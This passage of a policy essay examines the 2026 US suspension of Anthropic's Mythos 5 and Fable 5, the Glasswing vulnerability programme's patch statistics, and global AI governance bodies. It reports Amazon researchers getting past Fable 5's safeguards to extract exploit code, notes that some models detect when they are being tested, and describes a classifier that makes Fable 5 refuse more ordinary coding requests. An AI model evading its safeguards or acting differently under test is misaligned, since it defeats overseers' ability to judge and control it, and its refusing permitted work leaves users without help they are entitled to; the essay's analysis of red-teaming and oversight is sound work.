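The government said little in public about its reasons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited national security but gave no details. Fortune (2026) reported fears that users could bypass the models' safeguards, and South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported a wider concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia. A Commerce spokesman later spoke of keeping America the global leader in AI while safeguarding its security, but an order that serves one of these aims may not serve the other.

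The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the bypass unlocked only a narrow kind of behaviour. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, arguing that the same standard, applied generally, would stop nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

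Two weeks of testing supported Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, so the results deserve some suspicion. But it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which would have made a false account risky.

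The government could reasonably answer that it had to act before anyone knew how far the bypass went. A way past one safeguard sometimes leads to ways past others, and a few days' suspension does less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. This is a good argument for a short pause on Fable 5, but a much weaker one for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. The order also did a poor job of separating trustworthy users from dangerous ones. A vetted engineer at a European utility lost access, while the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check passports.

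Some Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off their technology at will. According to an analysis published by the IAPP, this was unlikely to have been the aim, because Americans lost the models too. The analysis instead explains the order as an attempt to deal with a safety problem using export control, the only legal tool immediately available. That explanation seems more plausible, but a hospital in Lyon whose supplier had built a service on Fable 5 could have lost that service whatever the motive.

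### The open letter

On 14 June, 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos.

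The signatories conceded that the models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits". But they argued that any assistant that helps people write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code, and that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could already do this. They concluded that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. Some signatories sell products that may depend on such models and had an interest in regaining access to them, but their argument doesn't rest on their authority. If an attacker can download a Chinese model that does the same job, the order mainly hinders people who obey it.

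This reply holds for the simple flaws in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos 5 on hard ones. Anthropic says no other model finds and exploits vulnerabilities as effectively as Mythos 5. The signatories had a strong case against restricting Fable 5, whose safeguards are meant to block the most dangerous uses, and a weaker case for letting more people use Mythos 5.

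### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to the South China Morning Post. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners before a full launch. OpenAI, which had looked like an alternative supplier for the EU, also depended on Washington's goodwill.

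The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

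Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small error is less likely to let a dangerous one through. The new classifier in the June update widened this margin, so Fable 5 now refuses more ordinary coding and debugging requests and passes them to an older model. The change made Fable 5 slightly less convenient for some users in order to block a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

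For Anthropic, the controls worked somewhat like conditional exclusion, since they ended after the company improved its safeguards and made commitments. But nobody had published the conditions beforehand, and at the end of June it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A rival developer couldn't learn from the episode how to avoid the same treatment. ENISA was worse off, because improving its own security would not have ended the ban.

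Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could adopt such a scale and say in advance what score would justify a suspension, although it would want people other than the developer to do the scoring.

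ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access to the newer version 5.1. ENISA had waited more than three months for access to Mythos 5, and the US controls account for only 18 days of that delay. Techzine reported long negotiations over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, which covers defensive use only.

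| Group | Early June | 12–26 June | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview, and for some Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview for some | Mythos models for approved organisations |
| Ordinary paying customers | Fable 5 from 9 June | Older Claude models | Fable 5.2 |
| Business customers with code to check | Fable 5 from 9 June | Older Claude models | Fable 5.2, and the results of Mythos 5 scans |
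| ENISA | An offer of access | An offer it couldn't take up | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 as of September |
| Chinese-owned companies | None | None | None |

Since 21 August, a business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan has been able to have Mythos 5 search its own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but it can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. Security companies are also building Mythos 5 into products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. Limiting access in these ways is a better restriction on a dual-use model than a rule about nationality, because it separates defensive results from offensive ones. An attacker who has stolen a company's code might still have it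 scanned for flaws.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

Glasswing can reduce risk only if somebody fixes the flaws the models find. The counts below, from Anthropic (2026), run up to 2 November and cover flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
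| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The security company VulnCheck put the share at about 4%, based on 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Both figures come from Anthropic's data. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 fixes behind the higher figure include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, though a released patch protects only those who install it.

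Neither count includes flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners found in their own products and fixed quietly. These fixes may be a large part of Glasswing's benefit, but outsiders cannot measure them. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has some reason to make a competitor's programme look bad, while Anthropic has reason to make it look good.

Maintainers are patching the flaws slowly. By 22 May they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. They patched another 532 over the next five months and a little more, or roughly 100 a month. At this pace they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some of these are false alarms or too trivial to fix, so the true backlog is smaller.

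Anthropic says the bottleneck is now human capacity to check and repair flaws, not the model's ability to find them. Because capacity is short, it hasn't yet reported many of the flaws it has confirmed. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, this looks more like the case where maintainers repaired 20 a month than the one where they repaired 100. Giving Mythos to more people who only search for flaws would add to the backlog, but giving it to people who can write and test repairs might reduce it.

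The number of duplicates in the ledger, meaning flaws that someone had already reported, rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, attackers may be finding them too. The increase is so large and fast that it probably also reflects a change in how Anthropic labels its findings.

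VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it traces to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger has been exaggerated. One of the two was a critical flaw in Ghost, a website publishing program, that let strangers read a site's database. The low number could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time, which is what Glasswing is for.

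### Maintainers and countries outside the programme

Open-source maintainers do much of the work created by a programme that few of them can join. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow its reports down, according to an update quoted by longform.social. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, received reports of five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos. After hours of checking, only one was left, and its severity was low. VulnCheck found that, of 34 later Anthropic reports that curl has made public, curl's developers had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed 9.

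Part of the trouble is that Anthropic has moved some of the checking to maintainers. By its figures, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without review by an outside firm. Projects can ask for unchecked reports, and a well-staffed one may prefer to get them early. Cornelißen's much smaller service checks every finding before reporting it and, by its own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He has an interest in promoting the service, and a small programme can choose easy cases, but the contrast suggests that sending fewer, better reports would get a higher share of them fixed. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security might help more if it pays for repairs, but it consists of credits for using Claude, which volunteers can't spend on living expenses.

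Countries outside Glasswing still receive some of its benefits. One of the published flaws was in DHIS2, a health information system that many developing countries' health ministries use. A ministry that installs a repair is safer even without access to Mythos. But a country without access can't use the model to search software it wrote itself, such as a national tax system, and no foreign partner will do the search for it. Access therefore matters more for software that only one country or company uses than for software that everybody shares.

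Partners also get earlier warning. A partner can learn about a flaw in its systems on the day the model finds it, which lets it disconnect the affected machines and gives it weeks to prepare. A bank outside the programme normally learns of the flaw when the maintainer publishes a fix, at the same time as attackers, and may have only hours. The disadvantage to outsiders is clear in principle, but nobody has published figures on how many were attacked in that interval.

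### No comparison without restrictions

Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. There might have been a wave of attacks, or defenders might have repaired far more software flaws. No catastrophe has happened since then, but that is compatible with both possibilities. Comparing Mythos with Fable 5, which has been public since July, doesn't help because Fable's safeguards block most of the uses in question.

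The 18 days of export controls are also a poor test of the effects of exclusion, because some partners kept the preview throughout and every customer could use older models. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates its ledger in infrequent batches, so the public data are too coarse to show whether repairs slowed in June.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, which gives some indication of how long the head start could last. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have expected to download a similar model in October or November 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after somewhat reducing its hacking ability. Nobody has shown that it equals Mythos Preview, but if the estimate is roughly right, most of the flaws that Anthropic reported during the head start were still unpatched when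 it ended.

Anthropic could have learned more with little extra effort. It had more suitable applicants than places, or could easily have found them, so it could have chosen by lottery among equally qualified organisations and admitted the winners some months before the others. Comparing breaches and repairs in the two groups would have shown how much early access helped the organisations that had it. It would not have shown what attackers would do with a public release, which is the larger unknown.

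### The WeChat flaw that Calif reported to Tencent

In a case that became public in September 2026, the American security start-up Calif showed another way to protect people who can't use a restricted model. With the help of AI models, Calif found a flaw in WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, that could be used to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm could have taken over one person's account and then spread through their contacts. Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Tencent fixed the flaw (Capelouto 2026, *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool*).

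Tencent didn't need a frontier model for this. Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese-owned companies, so Tencent couldn't have bought even an ordinary Claude subscription. It received a description of one flaw in its own product, which gave it no new ability to attack anyone. Calif kept its tools and methods, and WeChat users became safer, including Americans who use it to talk to relatives in China. *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don’t map neatly onto state borders".

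The early nuclear locks were similar because the United States could explain the idea to Soviet engineers without giving away a warhead. Software flaws are even easier to share, because a description of a flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the owner has fixed the program. Rivals could agree to exchange warnings about flaws even while they disagree about chips and models.

A company or a government might still have reasons to keep quiet. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the authorities within two days, so a warning to Tencent may reach the Chinese state before users are safe. Intelligence agencies in several countries also keep some vulnerabilities secret to use them, and an agency that wanted to read WeChat messages would have preferred Calif to say nothing. These worries are greater for software that both sides rely on than for an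 app whose users are mostly Chinese.

Tencent could also act on the warning because it employs thousands of engineers and controls its own app. A volunteer who maintains a software library may also need someone to write the fix, and a health ministry may need someone to install it.

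## Access and a say for those outside the leading developers

A country can have safety knowledge, use of AI models or a say in the rules without having the other two, though campaigners often call all three "inclusion". A health ministry that learns of a flaw in its software, for example, has gained some safety knowledge. It may also want to use a model like Mythos to search its own systems, and to help decide when companies may release such models.

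Tencent received a warning about the flaw in WeChat even though Anthropic won't sell it a Claude subscription. The European Union has its own AI law, yet its cybersecurity agency waited more than three months for access to Mythos 5. A clinic in Malawi may use a foreign chatbot every day while the country's government can't inspect the model or change its safeguards. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and how well it suits local conditions.

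A fear of misuse may justify withholding knowledge or a model, but not a vote on the rules. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asks for compulsory technology transfer, help with testing AI systems and an equal voice in setting standards. A government could reasonably grant the help with testing and the equal voice but refuse compulsory transfer, since it might spread dangerous capability along with useful tools.

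### Fairness and effectiveness

Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, use the term "Global AI Majority" for the people of Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. They argue that a few countries have most of the access to AI and influence over it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that Western countries and companies dominate rule-making and often sideline everyone else's priorities.

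The fairness argument is that people who bear a risk should have some say in the decisions that create it. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%, according to the United Nations panel. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models, so they made many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Widespread AI-assisted scams or a pandemic would still reach countries that had no part in those decisions, and poorer countries would have less money and fewer specialists to respond.

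These countries also benefit from AI that others paid to develop, but that is a weak objection because using a cheap translation app doesn't mean consenting to a risk of catastrophe. A better objection is that the argument justifies some say for those at risk but doesn't establish how much, and doesn't necessarily justify an equal vote for every state. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so giving each country one vote isn't obviously fair to Indians. A government with a seat may also use it to protect its own surveillance of the people it is supposed to represent.

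The effectiveness argument appeals to the interests of the leading states, because rules often need local staff and local consent to work. The United Nations panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Its example is an East African scam that uses a mobile money service and local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit. A tester in Nairobi could find that weakness faster than an American laboratory with no Swahili speakers. Consent matters because a ministry that thinks a foreign standard is useless to its citizens will probably not assign anyone to enforce it.

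This argument gives a developer good reason to consult Kenyans about mobile money, but Kenya's agreement adds little to a rule about how five companies protect their model weights. Countries that want a say in that rule have to argue mainly from fairness.

Adan and colleagues also take seriously the security and commercial worries of the states that lead in AI. They propose three approaches: aligning the two sides' interests, building institutions that more countries can join, and giving assurance that wider access will be safe. For example, a hospital network might use a medical model through a monitored service instead of receiving a copy of its weights. The developer could still stop misuse, and the hospitals would get most of what they need. But they would remain dependent on the developer, so a country that fears losing the service would still have a reason to want its own model.

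Their more basic near-term recommendations include internet connections, national data systems, AI education and stronger regional bodies. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, similarly suggests a hub for AI training and technical help, modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. A regional body seems especially useful for small states. Fifteen countries that could each afford only one specialist could run a competent testing team together, and a developer would find it harder to ignore the group.

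### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under the climate law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every state must help protect the climate, but a state owes more if it has done more to cause the problem or has more means to deal with it. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) gives as a major example the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 restated the principle, as *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) notes, although it asked every country for a climate plan.

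In July 2026 two coalitions of civil society groups called for the same principle to apply to AI, in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation. They argue that the rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from poor countries to rich ones. They want global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure in developing countries, as well as a worldwide public computing facility.

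The principle works well for deciding who should pay. Suppose countries created a €1 billion safety fund and divided the cost in proportion to their share of computing power in the 500 largest clusters. The United States would pay €750 million, China €150 million and everyone else €100 million. Computing power is an imperfect measure of responsibility, because a careful developer uses as much of it as a careless one and a data centre may serve a company from another country. But officials can count it, and it roughly reflects who can afford to contribute.

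Exempting developing countries, as the Kyoto Protocol did with its binding emission limits, works badly for safety rules. A small emitter that exceeds its limit adds a little to global warming, whereas one badly secured frontier model could cause a disaster wherever its developer is based. An exemption would also give careless companies a reason to move to exempt countries. Fixed categories of country can also become outdated. China had no binding limit under Kyoto because the treaty counted it as a developing country, but it later became the world's largest emitter and is now second only to the United States in AI.

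Kyoto also shows that differentiation can keep a major country out of a treaty. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The Senate would probably also reject an AI treaty that put no duties on Chinese developers.

Anyone who trains a frontier model, in any country, should therefore have to meet the same safety requirements. Funding, reporting duties and deadlines can vary with a country's means. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries aid and about ten extra years to meet many of its limits. A ten-year delay would be far too long for safety requirements on frontier models, but it might suit a rule that every government must have its own AI testing office.

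### What the phrase "global public good" can hide

COVID-19 vaccines show how the language of public goods can confuse these questions. In 2021 many people wanted governments to treat the vaccines as global public goods. Persad and Emanuel, in *Can COVID-19 Vaccines Be Global Public Goods?*, agreed that everyone should have access but called the description "inaccurate and counterproductive". A dose is rival, since only one person can receive it. The knowledge of how to make the vaccine is non-rival, but that knowledge alone doesn't enable a country without a factory to vaccinate anyone.

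*Global justice and the COVID-19 vaccine* (Saksena, 2021) criticized the phrase "global public good" on more political grounds. The phrase was useful for stressing the need for worldwide access, but it was poorly defined and ignored structural inequality between rich and poor countries. People could agree that vaccines belonged to everyone without agreeing that anyone in particular had to give up doses. Supplying vaccines worldwide required redistribution, which existing aid arrangements couldn't carry out effectively.

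Both criticisms apply to parts of AI. Safety findings can be published, like the vaccine recipe, but publication can't supply computing power or skilled staff, just as it can't supply doses or factories. The phrase can also make responsibility too diffuse. A company that skips its safety tests and a country with no AI industry could both easily sign a declaration that AI safety is everyone's shared duty.

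The term "public good" describes who benefits and leaves open who has to act. Clean air is a public good, for example, but a government can still make a polluting factory pay for a filter. Blomquist and colleagues argue that broad cooperation on AI safety must not weaken the accountability of the developers and states with the most power to make AI safe. They also worry that badly designed safety requirements could preserve old inequalities and hold back efforts to reduce poverty.

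The reply is logically right and gives no reason to drop the term, but it doesn't resolve Saksena's worry about how politicians use it. A statement that calls AI safety a global public good is much more useful if it also specifies which developers must run tests, which governments will check them, and who will pay for countries that can't afford their own inspectors.

### The Geneva Dialogue and the UN panel

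The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, counts 170 countries, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163. Even the lower number is a large change, because according to the United Nations panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in the main discussions of AI governance. If 163 of the UN's 193 members attended, at least 88 of those 118 did.

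Attendance gave them a voice but no power to make rules, because the Dialogue is a discussion forum that produces no binding decisions (Global Partners Digital, *UN AI Governance*). The co-chairs' summary, reproduced in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of growing agreement: AI has both promise and wide-ranging effects, gaps in infrastructure and skills decide which countries benefit, human rights and children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would reject these points, which set no requirements for developers.

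*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions made during the preparations, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. For a government whose schools lack computers, being able to use AI may well be more urgent than preventing a catastrophe that an American laboratory might cause. The members of a universal body will therefore probably want it to work on more than extreme risks.

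The UN's scientific panel presented its first assessment at the Dialogue. The panel's 40 members come from all the UN's regions, with two each from the United States and China, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

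The panel makes no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs thought they would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for rival governments to accept the same findings, but somebody else then has to turn them into rules. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safety with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. They want a formal channel from the panel to the diplomats, and a common safety baseline built from existing texts such as the OECD's AI principles and the companies' 2024 Seoul commitments.

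They also propose a trust fund, like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money take part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a separate $3 billion fund for AI capacity in developing countries, as Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* reported, but that fund would mostly help people use AI rather than give them a say.

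Helping countries take part in meetings costs far less than helping them build technical capacity. If sending two specialists to a meeting cost $15,000, bringing all 118 countries would cost under $1.8 million. The $3 billion, divided equally among the same countries, would give each about $25 million, enough for a good testing office but not for a frontier model. Paying only for travel won't do much, because a delegate who first sees a technical standard at the meeting can't influence it. The trust fund should also pay for people to read drafts in their own countries before the meeting.

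According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and one of its co-chairs is from Saint Kitts and Nevis. The General Assembly has not authorised any sessions after that, although it gave the scientific panel three years.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started an organisation with a permanent membership. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

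Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that by 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more.

The agreement covers only civilian AI (Magliveras, 2026). Its aims include building skills, encouraging open-source AI and aligning members' rules and technical standards. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no safety conditions for membership, so it doesn't use exclusion to make outsiders more careful. Members' financial contributions will follow the Universal Postal Union's classes and may take account of ability to pay, which is a modest form of differentiated responsibility.

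Members will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then be enough. If only three countries had ratified, two could hold a meeting, and Magliveras worries that one could then carry a decision. Under the two-thirds rule, both would have to agree unless one abstained, but it would still be odd for an organisation of three to write rules for the world.

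Supporters present the body as an answer to exclusion. At the launch Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) described it as a step towards making AI an international public good. Experts at a Brookings discussion were more sceptical. According to Tanner and colleagues, they noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered more publicity than clear commitments. Some said that China had so far done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

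The scepticism is fair, because the organisation hasn't begun work yet. On paper it offers members a vote and some help with using AI, but it doesn't oblige Chinese developers to share safety findings or let foreigners test their models. Requiring both would be more valuable to a country like Indonesia than another declaration. It would also show whether China accepts duties in its own organisation or mainly wants influence.

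Countries don't have to choose a side yet. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June and signed China's agreement in July. Kenya belongs to the international network of government AI institutes and also signed China's agreement in Shanghai. Countries that work with both sides could pass test results and incident reports between them, though each side may trust them less.

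### Whether universal bodies are too slow and too weak

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues for a system centred on the United Nations because no country or region can contain AI's risks alone. The usual objection to giving everyone a say is that large bodies take years and then agree on very little. The first two sessions of the Geneva Dialogue will be ten months apart, whereas the US export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

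Much of the difficulty of including every country comes from requiring consensus. If each of ten countries independently has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all ten accept it is about 90%. With 193 countries it falls to about 14% (0.99¹⁹³). Negotiators respond by removing whatever anyone dislikes. Requiring only a two-thirds majority would make agreement almost certain in this example. But most countries have no frontier developer, so they could pass a strict rule against the wishes of the United States and China, which could then ignore it.

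Smaller groups have similar trouble. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, oversaw about two years of negotiations on a binding AI treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) describes trade-offs that negotiators made to reach consensus. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that the treaty doesn't explicitly cover private companies' own use of AI and leaves that to individual states. This is a serious gap because private companies build nearly all the leading models. The US-led coalition that OpenAI proposed in September would be smaller still, and it has no penalties either.

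Universal membership is also compatible with strong rules, as the Montreal Protocol shows. But the Protocol began with a few dozen signatories, and others joined after it was already working. The objection is therefore a good reason to require tests of frontier models without waiting for 193 governments, but a poor reason to stop those governments from joining later or commenting while a smaller group writes the rules.

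A universal body can do other jobs reasonably fast. The UN panel published its preliminary assessment less than a year after the General Assembly set out its terms in August 2025. It could do so because scientists can record a disagreement without every government having to resolve it. One participant in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. That seems right for now, provided that someone with the power to enforce rules uses the panel's findings.

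### Outside researchers and government evaluators

Independent researchers make the same three claims on a smaller scale. They want to know what developers have found, to use models for testing, and to influence what companies must fix. Developers can give them partial access, because different tests require different kinds of access.

| Access | What outsiders can test | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
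| An ordinary account | Whether safeguards stop harmful answers | Hard to tell a tester from an attacker |
| A version with fewer safeguards | The worst the model could do | Dangerous answers leak |
| The model's internal activity, under supervision | Whether it hides what it knows | Testers learn how to copy the model |
| Access like an employee's | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | Trade secrets leak, or testers grow too close to the company |

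Shallow access is most useful when many people have it. If each independent tester has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw, ten testers have about an 18% chance of finding it and a hundred have about an 87% chance. Real testers often try the same tricks, so the gain is smaller, but people who speak different languages and know different kinds of fraud will duplicate each other's work less.

Deeper access requires more trust and can be limited to fewer people. The United Nations panel reports that some models can detect when they are being tested, so a good result from an ordinary account may be misleading. Researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can check this method on a closed model only if the developer lets them see that activity. Supervised access on the developer's computers would allow this without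 giving anyone the weights.

Researchers with ordinary accounts also need legal protection. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which good testers have to make, so a company could close a tester's account or sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either to people who test in good faith, for example by harming nobody, reporting a flaw privately and giving the company time to fix it before publishing. Judging testers by these actions is better than requiring a university post, which many capable testers don't have.

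A company's promise can't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and it isn't clear that it covers someone who tests a chatbot for biased medical advice. A law could protect both security research and this kind of testing. Applying the company promise to users everywhere would also help researchers outside the United States.

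Government evaluators have better access than most researchers, mainly through voluntary agreements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced that it would also evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Tanner and colleagues report. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Thirty days is enough for useful tests if the right people have access, but the order doesn't directly mention testing, and it gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. The standards institute that houses the Center has only an advisory role.

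Anthropic goes further by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but a developer that selects its own evaluators may prefer friendly ones. An independent body could choose them instead, and the developer could object only on stated security grounds. Participants in the Brookings discussion also suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should show only to evaluators. This would weaken the excuse that any disclosure helps attackers.

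Outside testers can find what a developer has missed. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, though the gap they found was perhaps not very dangerous. But Amazon is not a typical outsider, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and has its own lawyers and direct contact with the company. A graduate student in Dhaka who found the same gap might have worried about losing an account, and might not have known whom to tell. The report also led to a worldwide shutdown of both models, which could make the next researcher hesitate or make a developer less eager to invite testers. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating bypasses would help if governments adopted it, because a tester could then report a minor bypass without expecting the government to shut down the model.
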